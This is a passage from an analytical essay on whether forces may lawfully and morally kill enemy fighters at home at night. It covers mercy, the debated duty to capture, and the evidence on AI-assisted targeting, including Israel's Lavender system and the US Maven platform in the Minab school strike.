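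According to Just Security's *“Hunting” the October 7 Attackers* (2026), a legal analysis of the campaign, taking part in the massacre does not by itself make someone a lawful target today. He must be a current member of the fighting organization or be taking a direct part in hostilities at the time of the strike, though what he did in 2023 can be evidence of either. If the tractor driver was neither, the law required Israel not to kill him, and sparing him might not have been mercy.

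Leveringhaus holds that a killing can be permissible and still undesirable. Zając can accept this and still say that sparing the man is usually worse. They disagree about how much good mercy does and how often, and neither offers figures. Zając's argument is strong for commanders and for experienced fighters who would soon be back at the front. It is much weaker for conscripts and junior members who are unlikely to kill anyone, and it gives no good reason to kill the child in Afghanistan.

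### Whether losing a chance of mercy wrongs anyone

Even if it would have been good to spare the man in the invented case, he doesn't necessarily have a complaint if nobody was in a position to spare him. When a generous person happens to walk home by a different street, a beggar loses the chance of some money, but nobody has wronged him.

A critic can point out that people sentenced to death do have a right to be considered for mercy. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, gives them the right to seek a pardon, though not to receive one. If a governor burned every petition unread, the prisoners would have a serious grievance, even if he would have refused every petition after reading it.

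The man at home seems closer to the beggar than to the prisoner. A government that holds a prisoner can take as long as it likes to consider his petition, and usually puts nobody in danger by sparing him. It has also set up a procedure for mercy and told the prisoner that he may use it, whereas an attacker has promised his enemy no such procedure.

The German in the bath in Graves's story had a chance of mercy as long as Graves held the rifle, and he lost it when Graves gave the rifle to someone less reluctant. This doesn't reflect well on Graves, but the man would have been no better off if Graves had shot him himself. It's hard to say what complaint the German could have about the handover that he couldn't have about being shot by Graves. An army that replaces a hesitant rifleman with a quick approval and a bomb is doing something similar. We may reasonably regret the lost chance of kindness,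 as Leveringhaus does, but the army has not taken anything that the enemy had a right to.

The argument from respect therefore fails as far as ordinary mercy is concerned, because its last step says that the enemy is wronged.

The law may permit an attacker to kill child soldiers and slave soldiers, but they have done nothing to forfeit their moral claim to life, so an attacker who could spare them without unreasonable sacrifice probably owes it to them. If a targeting process could easily have shown that the target was a child, but left no one able to act on this, the child may well have been wronged. In that case, sparing the child is a matter of justice and not only mercy, even though the law doesn't enforce it.

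### The Israeli judgment and the ICRC's guidance

An adult who chose to fight may have no right to mercy, but he might still have a right to be captured rather than killed if capture would serve his enemies just as well. Courts and lawyers have argued over this for about two decades.

In December 2006 the Israeli Supreme Court, ruling on the army's policy of targeted killing, held that the army may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities "if a less harmful means can be employed". The court had in mind arrest, investigation and trial. It did not require them in every case, because arrest is sometimes impossible, sometimes so dangerous for soldiers that the law doesn't require it, and sometimes more harmful to innocent people nearby. The judges thought arrest might be most practical in occupied territory, where the army controls the area.

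In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, Goodman (2013) highlights the court's statement that arrest "is a possibility which should always be considered". He reads the judgment as requiring soldiers to accept some risk to take a suspect alive, since only a very great risk excuses them from trying.

The judgment concerned civilians who take part in fighting. The court had no separate category for people whom an army may attack because they belong to an armed group, and according to Just Security, it is unclear what the judges would have decided if they had used one. A government lawyer could argue that the man in the invented case is a member of an armed group rather than a participating civilian, so the duty to consider arrest doesn't cover him. That result would be odd, because a full-time fighter is no harder to arrest than a part-time one.

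Section IX of the ICRC's guidance limits force against anyone who may lawfully be attacked to what is "actually necessary" for a legitimate military aim in the situation at hand. The ICRC derives this limit by combining two general principles. Military necessity permits only the force needed to make the enemy submit, and humanity forbids suffering and destruction beyond that. In the ICRC's view, attackers do not have an unlimited right to kill a person just because the law doesn't protect him from attack, but they also have no obligation to capture people regardless of the circumstances.

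The ICRC expects the rule to add little in a large battle between organized forces, but it may be decisive when troops go after specific individuals in conditions that resemble police work, particularly in territory they control. In one of its examples, which is very close to the invented case, a rebel commander puts aside his weapons and uniform and visits relatives in a government-held area. He remains a lawful target, but the government's forces may be able to capture him without killing him.

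The ICRC is more cautious than the Israeli court about requiring forces to accept danger. It says that forces "can hardly be required" to take extra risks, to themselves or to civilians, to capture an armed enemy alive. But it adds that killing an enemy, or not giving him an opportunity to surrender, would "defy basic notions of humanity" if there is manifestly no need for lethal force. This is a narrow exception to the usual rule that an attacker need not give the enemy a chance to surrender first.

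The experts the ICRC consulted split over section IX. One group thought that soldiers could use lethal force only if capture was impossible, and another insisted that the law imposed no duty to capture. Yet nobody argued that soldiers must run greater risks to save an enemy's life, or that they could lawfully kill someone when there was manifestly no military need.

### The dispute between Goodman and his critics

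Goodman, who teaches law at New York University, thinks the ICRC reached roughly the right conclusion but overlooked the best legal basis for it, which he finds in two articles of Additional Protocol I. Article 35 prohibits methods of warfare that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and he argues that a manifestly unnecessary death is such an injury. Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat, which he thinks includes anyone who is completely defenseless and at the enemy's mercy. He summarized his rule on the blog Lawfare. It applies, for example, when capture would be as effective as killing and add no risk to the attacking force.

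His examples are easier to judge than the general principle. A special forces unit secures a house and finds an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned. The soldiers could easily seize him, but they shoot him in the back of the head. In another, a platoon that has cleared a town finds an enemy fighter hiding at the bottom of a well with a handgun but no food or rope. The platoon is in no hurry, yet its commander has three grenades dropped on the fighter.

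The legal scholar Michael Schmitt opposes the rule. According to Goodman's account of his earlier work, Schmitt points out that Article 57 of the Protocol expressly requires attackers to choose targets in a way that reduces danger to civilians, and that no article requires anything similar for combatants. He accepts that armies often restrain themselves, but attributes this to policy. He also objects to the word "actually" in the ICRC's rule, because it could condemn an attacker who reasonably but mistakenly believed that force was necessary. In *Wound, capture, or kill* (2013), his direct reply to Goodman, Schmitt calls the obligation "purported".

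Others agree with Schmitt. Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013), in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, say that the law permits lethal force "as a first resort" against an identified enemy fighter, and that this authority ends only when he is out of the fight. In *Corn, Blank, Jenks, and Jensen Respond to Goodman on Capture-Instead-of-Kill* (2013), they accuse Goodman of confusing law with policy. Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013) disputes Goodman's use of his sources, arguing that one scholar he cites was writing about weapons that make death inevitable even after the battle is over, not about choosing to kill someone instead of capturing him.

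Goodman concedes that no treaty states his rule outright and that evidence of state practice is a problem for it. But he notes that his opponents haven't produced examples of states claiming a right to kill people they could safely capture. He quotes John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, who said in 2011 that the administration had an "unqualified preference" for taking suspects into custody when it could. This supports both sides a little, because American practice fits Goodman's rule but Brennan called it a policy.

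Whether capture is a legal duty or only a policy preference matters most when capture is inconvenient, because a government can abandon a preference more easily than a legal duty. Goodman cites a journalist's account in which the Obama administration's difficulty in holding suspects gave it an incentive to kill them or let them go.

The critics are probably right that there is no general duty to capture. States that wrote detailed rules to protect civilians are unlikely to have put such a large restriction on killing soldiers into a rule about unnecessary suffering. But Goodman and the ICRC defend a much narrower restriction, and an army would seem to lose little by giving up the right to shoot the man in the shower. Article 41 offers a fairly natural reason to protect him, because soldiers standing in his bathroom already have him in their power.

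That reasoning doesn't extend easily to the man in the invented case. An aircraft overhead can kill him but can't take him prisoner, so he isn't in anyone's power in the same way. If the law protects him, it must be because the force could have sent someone else to capture him. This point of law is less settled, but the moral case for it is good. Kaufman's defense of attacks on sleeping soldiers permits them only when they are necessary, and it is hard to call a death necessary if police could safely have arrested the man. A force that bombs him anyway seems to wrong him even though he was a lawful target throughout, which the argument from mercy could not show.

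### Whether anyone could arrest the man at home

Whether arrest is feasible depends mainly on who controls the area around the house. Suppose the attacker's own troops or police patrol the street. The Israeli court would require the army to consider arrest and to carry it out unless the danger was too great. The ICRC and Goodman would also require arrest if it added no risk and worked as well as killing. Corn and colleagues would say the army may bomb the house if it respects the rules that protect civilians, though it might have good policy reasons to arrest the target, such as the chance to question him.

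A man can be easier to arrest at home at night. At 2 a.m. the force thinks it knows where he is, he is probably asleep, and his comrades may be elsewhere. His family may be there too, and a raid could lead to shooting in a crowded house, but bombing the house would probably be worse for them. So although the court warned that an arrest can endanger bystanders more than an attack does, that risk would seldom justify bombing a man who is at home with his family.

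Now suppose the house is in a district the enemy holds. Soldiers would have to fight their way in and out, and some might die. Neither the ICRC nor Goodman's basic rule would require them to attempt capture, and the Israeli court would probably excuse them from trying once someone had considered it. Technology may change the answer in some places. In Ukraine, forces have used drones and ground robots to take prisoners, and Zając thinks armies with machines to spare could attempt capture more often. Someone would still have to hold the prisoner afterwards.

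In a third case, local police could easily arrest the man, but their government would prefer an ally to bomb him. Goodman raises this possibility about Yemen, where the government might want to avoid the political trouble of keeping a militant in detention. Killing the man would then bring no military advantage over arresting him, so Goodman's rule would forbid it. If the law instead leaves the choice entirely to the attacker, the ally may kill him even when the only reason is political convenience.

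A force may also be able to wait and arrest the man tomorrow at little risk, if it can follow him until he passes a checkpoint. Goodman's example of the well suggests that a force with plenty of time should use some of it. But a man at home, unlike a man in a well, may leave by the back door and attack somebody the next morning. How long a force should wait depends on how likely it is to lose him and what he would do next, and none of these rules sets a specific length of time.

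The reviewer is badly placed to raise any of this because he has 20 seconds to decide on the nomination and, in the invented case, no authority over police or ground troops. The aircrew is in an even worse position. Goodman allows that the duty might fall mainly on senior commanders and planners, since they decide what equipment soldiers have and therefore what choices they face. Likewise, if planners let the reviewer only approve a bombing or reject the name, he can't choose arrest, however careful he is.

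So whoever decides what the force will do with the names on its strike list would be the first to consider capture. For each man, that person would have to ask who controls the place where he is likely to be, whether anyone could seize him there, and what the attempt would risk. Somebody would have to ask again when the man moves, because a fighter whom nobody could reach last week may now be staying at his mother's house near a police station.

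Goodman points out that such a rule could put the burden of proof on either side. If a strike is lawful unless someone shows that killing was unnecessary, an army with thousands of names can ignore the question and will rarely be held to account. If the attacker must show that killing was necessary, somebody has to look into each case, which would slow down work on the list. For an urgent target in enemy territory, that might be a pointless delay. But for a man in a town the army already controls, it would take a call to the local commander before 1:40. By 2:20, the aircraft is overhead and the only choice left is whether to drop the bomb.

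## What a reviewer could know about a person at home at night

Each of these reasons for holding fire can help the man in the invented case only if someone involved in the strike can find out that it applies to him. A man asleep indoors is a hard case for this test of information. How much a reviewer could learn about him is partly a question of fact. Most of the public evidence comes from Gaza, where Israeli intelligence officers and the Israeli military have given conflicting accounts.

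### What six officers said about Lavender

The most detailed account is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine published in April with its sister site, Local Call. Its author, Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. He reported that all six had served in the war and worked directly with AI that generated targets. The investigation's findings about how people used the software depend on these officers, and some details come from only one or two of them.

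They described a program called Lavender that rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The program learned the traits of known members and looked for the same traits in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of traits such a program might use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

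Anyone whose rating passed a threshold became a potential target. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, but the number changed with the threshold. A senior officer called B. said that his colleagues attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran out of targets. The 37,000 figure is the number of people the software marked at one setting, not the number Israel attacked or killed.

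About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had identified about 90% of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the program had chosen someone. For suspected junior fighters, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was male, because the armed wings have no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, because it doesn't take long to tell whether a voice is a man's or a woman's.

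This check could not have caught what B. described as the most common mistake. A wanted man would give his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, and the army would bomb that person in his house with his family. A reviewer who listened for a male voice would have heard one. The check might have caught a phone that a fighter had given to his wife, but it would have done little to protect the policemen, civil defense workers and relatives of militants whom Lavender also marked by mistake.

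The 10% error rate is uncertain. If the sample contained 400 names, chance could move the result by only about three percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that it is unclear what counted as a correct answer. +972 Magazine describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing, and many people worked for the Hamas government without fighting. A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, more than 10% of the people marked were not fighters. The rate would probably also have risen whenever officers lowered the threshold.

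Two of the officers nevertheless defended the method. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". The other said that checking a junior militant carefully wasn't worth an intelligence officer's time in a war. B.'s point deserves some weight, since a fair judgment of Lavender would compare its mistakes with those that tired and grieving analysts make without it.

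A second program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. According to Abraham, the army systematically attacked people at home, usually at night with their families present, because its intelligence systems could find them more easily there.

+972 Magazine reported that the army had several times struck a home, usually at night, when the target was not inside, because officers had not verified in real time that he was there. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quoted one source who said this had happened to him "many times", with the result that "you killed a family for no reason".

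It is unclear how many strikes used the 20-second procedure. An officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly didn't approve the wholesale use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war, and another source said that a few weeks passed before everyone Lavender marked went into the tracking systems. These officers may have worked in different places or had different operations in mind. The sources agreed that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating junior targets in large numbers for attacks on homes.

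### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military rejects much of this. In its longest reply, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to give analysts up-to-date information about members of armed groups. It denies that the database is a list of confirmed fighters whom the army may attack. The military also denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one.

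By this account, software only helps analysts gather and study intelligence. Military directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions. Staff must then assess the military advantage and civilian harm expected from striking it, and commanders judge whether the harm would be excessive based on everything they know beforehand. The military says it also reviews targets before strikes and chooses bombs to suit the building and its surroundings. It defends unguided bombs as standard weapons that trained pilots can drop precisely, and says a clear majority of its munitions were guided. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

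The military told +972 Magazine much the same. It called the software "auxiliary tools" for officers who handle incrimination, meaning establishing that someone is a legitimate target, and it denied that a kill list existed. If reviews went as the military describes, a reviewer knew far more than a name and a voice. He would have seen the intelligence behind the nomination, and might have noticed that the man had quit or that the file was about the man's cousin.

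The six officers' account that Israel had a program that rated people has better support than the military's, though how officers used it is a separate question. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI center described a tool that scored people by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said in footage that +972 Magazine obtained. This is hard to reconcile with the army's claim that it has no system that tries to predict who is a terrorist. The military could perhaps answer that ranking people for an analyst to examine does not identify anyone. The lecturer himself emphasized that people of "flesh and blood" take the final decisions.

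There is less evidence on the second question. The military mostly described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be true if some units ignored or relaxed the rules during those weeks. A directive is poor evidence that anyone followed it, but an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name may not know what colleagues had done with the file. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems, but that the evidence suggests an emphasis on speed over accuracy.

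### What later investigators could confirm

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the Israeli military's digital tools, using officials' public statements, press reports, interviews and data that the military had apparently posted online by mistake. The report described Lavender as a program that gives residents of Gaza a suspicion score. Human Rights Watch believes the tool in the 2023 lecture was either Lavender or another program that uses the same technique, positive-unlabeled learning.

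This technique trains a program on confirmed fighters and treats everyone else as unknown, so the training data includes no confirmed civilians. Engineers therefore can't tell from that data alone how often the program misclassifies civilians as fighters, and someone has to check a sample by hand, as the intelligence staff reportedly did. Human Rights Watch thinks the method relies heavily on guesswork and is unfit for deciding whom an army may attack.

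Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the military was using a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not confirm other technical details. It could not document when or where the military used any of the four tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. Its confirmation supports the officers' claims about the software's purpose, but does not show how carefully people reviewed the names.

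Human Rights Watch concluded that phone location data can't reliably establish where a particular person is at a given time, the finding that matters most for the man in the invented case. Cell towers give only an approximate position, and people in a war often change phones or numbers. The data the military posted by mistake, which appeared to be partly for projecting civilian harm, contained population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Such figures give a rough idea of how many people live in a district, but they don't show who is in a particular house on a given night.

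Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In an interview about the paper, *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), they say that Lavender comes early in the process and that its results pass through coordination and timing systems into the attack schedules of aircraft, artillery or ground troops. If so, a crew could receive a time and coordinates without learning how weak the evidence was. But Rehak's account of the data behind the scores relies partly on earlier journalism, so the interview only partly corroborates the six officers.

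In September 2026, Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, introduced their documentary of the same name, which is based on new interviews with people who ran the strikes. The title is the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage. NAZA Documentary, a website about the film, gives the number of intelligence officers interviewed as 24. That would be many more than the earlier six, although the witnesses are again anonymous and Abraham again helped to collect their accounts.

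In *‘NAZA’ is a blistering indictment of Israel’s deep moral rot*, an article about the film, +972 Magazine's deputy editor Reiff (2026) describes a soldier who oversaw airstrikes that he knew, through surveillance, would kill entire families. On this account, officers sometimes knew who was inside a home before it was struck. An army that can find out that a whole family is at home can sometimes also find out that the person it is targeting is ill or only 15.

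Israel's military, the IDF, categorically rejected the film's allegations on September 11. It objected that nobody could verify who the witnesses were, or even whether they had served. Three weeks later it issued a detailed rebuttal. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reports that the IDF denied letting AI select targets, approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, or ignoring the results of its strikes. i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026) reports that the IDF also complained that the film relied on uncorroborated testimony from junior intelligence personnel. The Jerusalem Post put the military's position in its headline, *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

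The objection to anonymity is fair, though soldiers who admit to possible war crimes have an obvious reason to hide their names. The objection to their rank is weaker here, because junior officers are good witnesses to what was on their own screens, even if they are poor witnesses to national strategy and may not know what checks their superiors made.

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that when people approve targets in seconds, a human signature reveals "remarkably little" about who is being killed or why. He is right if the officers' account is accurate, but according to the military, the signature follows a real investigation.

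Even a real investigation may not locate the target. According to Middle East Eye's summary, a later inquiry by +972 Magazine and Local Call found that the army often couldn't pinpoint Hamas commanders and bombed wide areas instead. In some cases it dropped several 2,000-pound bombs and still failed to kill the man it was after. These were senior commanders, whom an army would presumably try hardest to find.

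### The June 2025 strikes on homes in Iran

Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 is a useful comparison because Israel had spent years studying a small number of people. Early on June 13, its aircraft fired missiles at the homes of nuclear scientists. ProPublica interviewed ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials and reported that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had dossiers on 11 scientists that gave the locations of their bedrooms. Agents inside Iran had watched their apartments. The Times of Israel's *Operation Narnia* (2025) relays an Israeli television report that the scientists died asleep in bed.

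These accounts do not establish that AI nominated any of the people killed. An intelligence officer who helped select targets said AI was used to sift quickly through large amounts of data, according to Associated Press reporting in Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025). But his own task was to compile a list of Iranian generals, including where they worked and spent their free time, and another official said spies helped identify the top scientists.

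A Jewish World Review article, drawing on a Washington Post investigation, reports that analysts listed Iran's 100 most important nuclear scientists and cut the list to about a dozen. ProPublica mentions AI only in connection with a 2020 killing, in which facial recognition helped direct a remote-controlled machine gun. AI may well have found evidence about some of the people who died in June 2025, but that is different from proposing that Israel kill them.

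The same caution applies to the war that began in February 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) describes a classified platform that searches stolen data for clues to where Iran's leaders are and how they behave. Officials presented it as a way to find people, and it seems closer to "Where's Daddy?" than to Lavender.

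A strike in June 2025 bears directly on the test of information. A former senior Israeli officer told the Inquirer that the strike on Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, was adjusted as he moved from an office to a nearby apartment. Officials said that missiles were redirected in flight as targets moved. However, Euronews reported that the head of the Guard's missile program, presumably the same man, died in an underground bunker. If the officer was right, people who could still steer the weapon were receiving information about what the target was doing. They used it to keep up with him, but they could have used the same link to call off a strike on a man who was surrendering.

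Even years of preparation left gaps. Dawn reported that the scientist Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber survived an attack on June 13 that killed his 17-year-old son, and that Iranian television later announced that Sedighi Saber had died in another strike. The Post and the investigative group Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties in five strikes aimed at scientists, and The Jerusalem Post reported that all 71 were deaths. One strike in Tehran killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby.

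A dossier on a man's bedroom also could not show that Israel was entitled to kill him. Straight Arrow News' *Israel’s ‘Operation Narnia’ to strike Iran was years in the making* describes the scientists as civilians. The Israeli military said it had killed them for advancing Iran's nuclear weapons program. If they were civilians, membership in an armed force could not justify attacking them, even if their identities were certain.

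### What home and darkness conceal

An aircraft's infrared camera can pick out a warm body in a dark field, but it generally can't see through a roof. Other evidence is staler at night because a sleeping man makes no calls and meets nobody. His phone gives off much the same signal from the bedside table whether he is home or has gone out without it.

A reviewer also cannot identify a fighter at home by the uniform and rifle that an enemy in a trench usually has. In bed, an active fighter looks much like a man who quit last year or one who never joined, so the reviewer depends almost entirely on the file.

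Waiting for people to go home can change who gets hit. Suppose a strike list has 1,000 men on it, 100 of whom have left the group. The 900 active fighters sleep at home one night in four, and the 100 who have left sleep there every night. On the first night, the tracker would find 225 active fighters and all 100 of those who had left at home. Men who had left would then be 31% of those found, although they are only 10% of the list.

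These numbers are invented, and the effect would disappear if active fighters were at home as often as everyone else. It would also shrink if the force kept the same list and waited for the rest to come home. But a force that attacks whoever is at home and then adds new names will keep attacking men who have quit before active fighters. The same is true of fighters who are at home recovering from wounds.

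Defenders of night strikes can reasonably say that a man is more likely at 2 a.m. than at noon to be where the records place him. This helps the force find him, but it doesn't help anyone learn his condition.

### What would reveal each reason to hold fire

The table below applies the test of information to the man in the invented case. It assumes a score built from his past contacts and movements, a tracker that reports only his phone's location, and an aircraft camera that shows the outside of the house.

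| Reason to hold fire | What would reveal it | Who might have it | Would a score show it? | Would phone location show it? | Would an overhead image show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | He comes out with his hands up, or calls to offer to give himself up | Aircrew, drone operators, whoever takes the call | No | No | Yes, if he is outside and somebody is watching |
| Wounds or sickness | Hospital records, calls about his condition, the sight of people carrying him | Medical staff, relatives, analysts who monitor calls | No, and time near other casualties could raise it | At most a hint, such as a week at a hospital | Only if he is outside and visibly helpless |
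| Having left the group | Months of ordinary work without contact, or word from people who know him | Analysts with recent records, informants, employers | Only if its designers gave enough weight to recent changes | Partly, over several months, but not from one night | Hardly ever |
| Being a child or coerced | A date of birth, or evidence of threats against him or his family | Registry staff, relatives, informants, analysts | Age only if designers included it; coercion almost never | No | A small child perhaps, if outside; coercion no |
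| Feasible arrest | Who controls the street, and whether troops or police could reach him safely | Local commanders, police, planners | No | It would give a place to check against a map of friendly forces | Partly, by showing routes and guards |
| Grounds for mercy | Something he does or says that moves the person who learns of it | Anyone watching him, or analysts who read his messages | No | No | Occasionally, if he is outside |

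Most of the entries in the score column are "no" because the score measures only how closely a person resembles known members. Its designers could improve some of these entries fairly easily. Age is among the simplest facts a government records, yet one of +972 Magazine's sources said that Lavender marked some minors and that being over 17 "was not a condition".

The row on arrest is unusual because the most important information is the position of the force's own patrols, which the force knows even when it can't see inside the home. If a reviewer doesn't learn that there is a police post two streets away, it is because nobody has told him.

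Mercy depends most on chance. The soldiers in Walzer's stories held fire because of something they happened to see, and the crew above the house will probably see nothing like that. An analyst who has read a man's messages to his mother might still find a reason to pity him, but a reviewer will see those messages only if the file includes them.

### A good file and a rifle sight

A defender of these methods can argue that if respect for an enemy requires attention to him as an individual, a reviewer may be better placed to show it than a soldier. A rifleman who fires at a figure 300 yards away doesn't know the man's name or age, whether he volunteered, or whether he was planning to desert that night. Graves knew nothing about the German except that he was taking a bath. A reviewer with a good file might know all of these things about a man and have time to think about them without being under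 fire.

This is largely right. Three of the reasons in the table are hard for a rifleman to discover: that a man has left the group, is there under threat, or is slightly too young to fight. These facts are more likely to be in records than visible from a trench, so a careful reviewer could spare people whom a decent soldier would have shot without hesitation.

Knowing who someone is, though, differs from seeing what he is doing now. An analyst can study a man for a year and learn his rank, his cousins' names and which room he sleeps in without knowing that he broke his back this afternoon. The rifleman may know nothing about the man's past, but he can see him drop his weapon.

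How much the lack of a live picture matters depends on which reasons for sparing someone are likely to apply. A man asleep at 2 a.m. is very unlikely to be surrendering, and on most nights he won't be badly wounded either. The likelier reasons to spare him are that he has quit, that he is too young, that someone forced him to join, or that police could arrest him in the morning. A good file and a call to the local commander could reveal most of these. So before the first bomb falls on a house at night, a reviewer usually loses more by not reading the file properly than by having no live picture.

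For the same reason, the dispute over Lavender matters a great deal here. If Israeli analysts examined each nomination, as the military says they must, many of them could have discovered that a target had left Hamas or was a minor. If they only listened for a male voice, they could have discovered neither, even where Israel already had the evidence. An officer called A. said the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform "in the past year or two". Under such a rule, a reviewer who learned that a man had quit 18 months earlier might not have seen that as a reason to stop.

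## Whether a reviewer has the time and authority to stop a strike

A reviewer can know a good reason to spare a man and still be unable to act on it. The test of opportunity is whether he can act, and it has four parts. Whoever learns of the reason needs time to think about it and the power to reject the nomination. If someone has already approved the nomination, he needs the power to recall the strike, or a quick way to reach somebody who can. He also needs to be reasonably free from pressure to agree, whether from his commanders or from his own trust in the software.

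A review process can give reviewers enough time but too little authority, or the reverse. Having an hour to review each name does little to prevent a strike if the commander restores every name the reviewer removes from the list.

### Time to think

Israel's Lavender program reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people. At the reported 20 seconds each, one person working eight hours a day could review them all in about 26 days, and ten people could finish in under three. At 30 minutes each, one person would need more than six years without a day off, but 200 people would need only about 12 days.

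A large army can carefully review a very long list of names, though this takes many analysts or many days. If it gives each name 20 seconds instead, the shortage of time is partly its own choice. It may have good reasons for that choice, since experienced intelligence officers are scarce and the fighters on the list may be killing people while the reviews go on.

The sums don't measure how anyone spent their time. The army may never have reviewed all 37,000 names, and the half hour is only an illustration. A reviewer may need two minutes to clear up one case and a week for another.

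The 20-second figure is disputed. Citing a Washington Post investigation, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that early reports of operators having only seconds were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, responsibility moves up the chain of command, but a reviewer whose commander accepts a score and a brief check as enough still has little chance to find a reason to refrain.

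American officials have boasted about the speed of their targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, submitted a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee in May. He wrote that in the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, two software platforms had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks and "compress targeting timelines from days into seconds". One was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and targeting work on one display.

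According to the same statement, the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. The two claims presumably describe different steps, but Stanley doesn't explain which step now takes seconds, and neither figure measures how long a person looked at a target. Software can save days by moving files between offices faster, without reducing the time anyone spends thinking about a target. The total of 13,000 targets doesn't prove that reviewers rushed either, since fifty people working eight-hour days could divide up the targets, spend half an hour on each, and finish in a little over 16 days.

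Critics worry that faster targeting also shortens the time reviewers spend thinking. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress on September 16 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The worry is reasonable, but it is a judgment about the effects of speed. Researchers could test it against records of how long officers spent on each target.

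### Power to reject

The worst known targeting error of the Iran war had little to do with a lack of time. On the first day, a Tomahawk missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who said that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Other counts range from about 150 to 175. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had been inside its compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

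The case illustrates how a target can stay approved after an analyst doubts it, though it offers no direct evidence about mercy or surrender because the target was a building. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote that the school was on a preselected list and that the Pentagon had relied on outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. One analyst had reportedly raised concerns as early as 2019, yet the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

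According to a Chinese news site's summary of American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An analyst noticed the change and recorded it, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

Somebody had the decisive fact nearly seven years before the missile hit but had no effective way to get the building off the list. Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns and for anyone to review a target after a concern is reported.

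The role of AI is less clear. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. Erfan (2026) writes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that the investigators found that flawed intelligence, old imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The newsletter's headline goes further than those findings. According to 凤凰网, some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

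EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays another Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said on October 23 that he believed a human made the final decision. According to Common Dreams, House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had identified the school and whether a human had verified the target. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded answers again in July. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

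People had classified the school as a military site years earlier and had kept confirming it, so it would be wrong to say that AI chose it. If Maven recommended the site, the software probably repeated their mistake, though a recommendation might still have discouraged anyone from looking again. The reports best support the conclusion that some officers relied on the software for a check that, according to its maker, it was not meant to perform.

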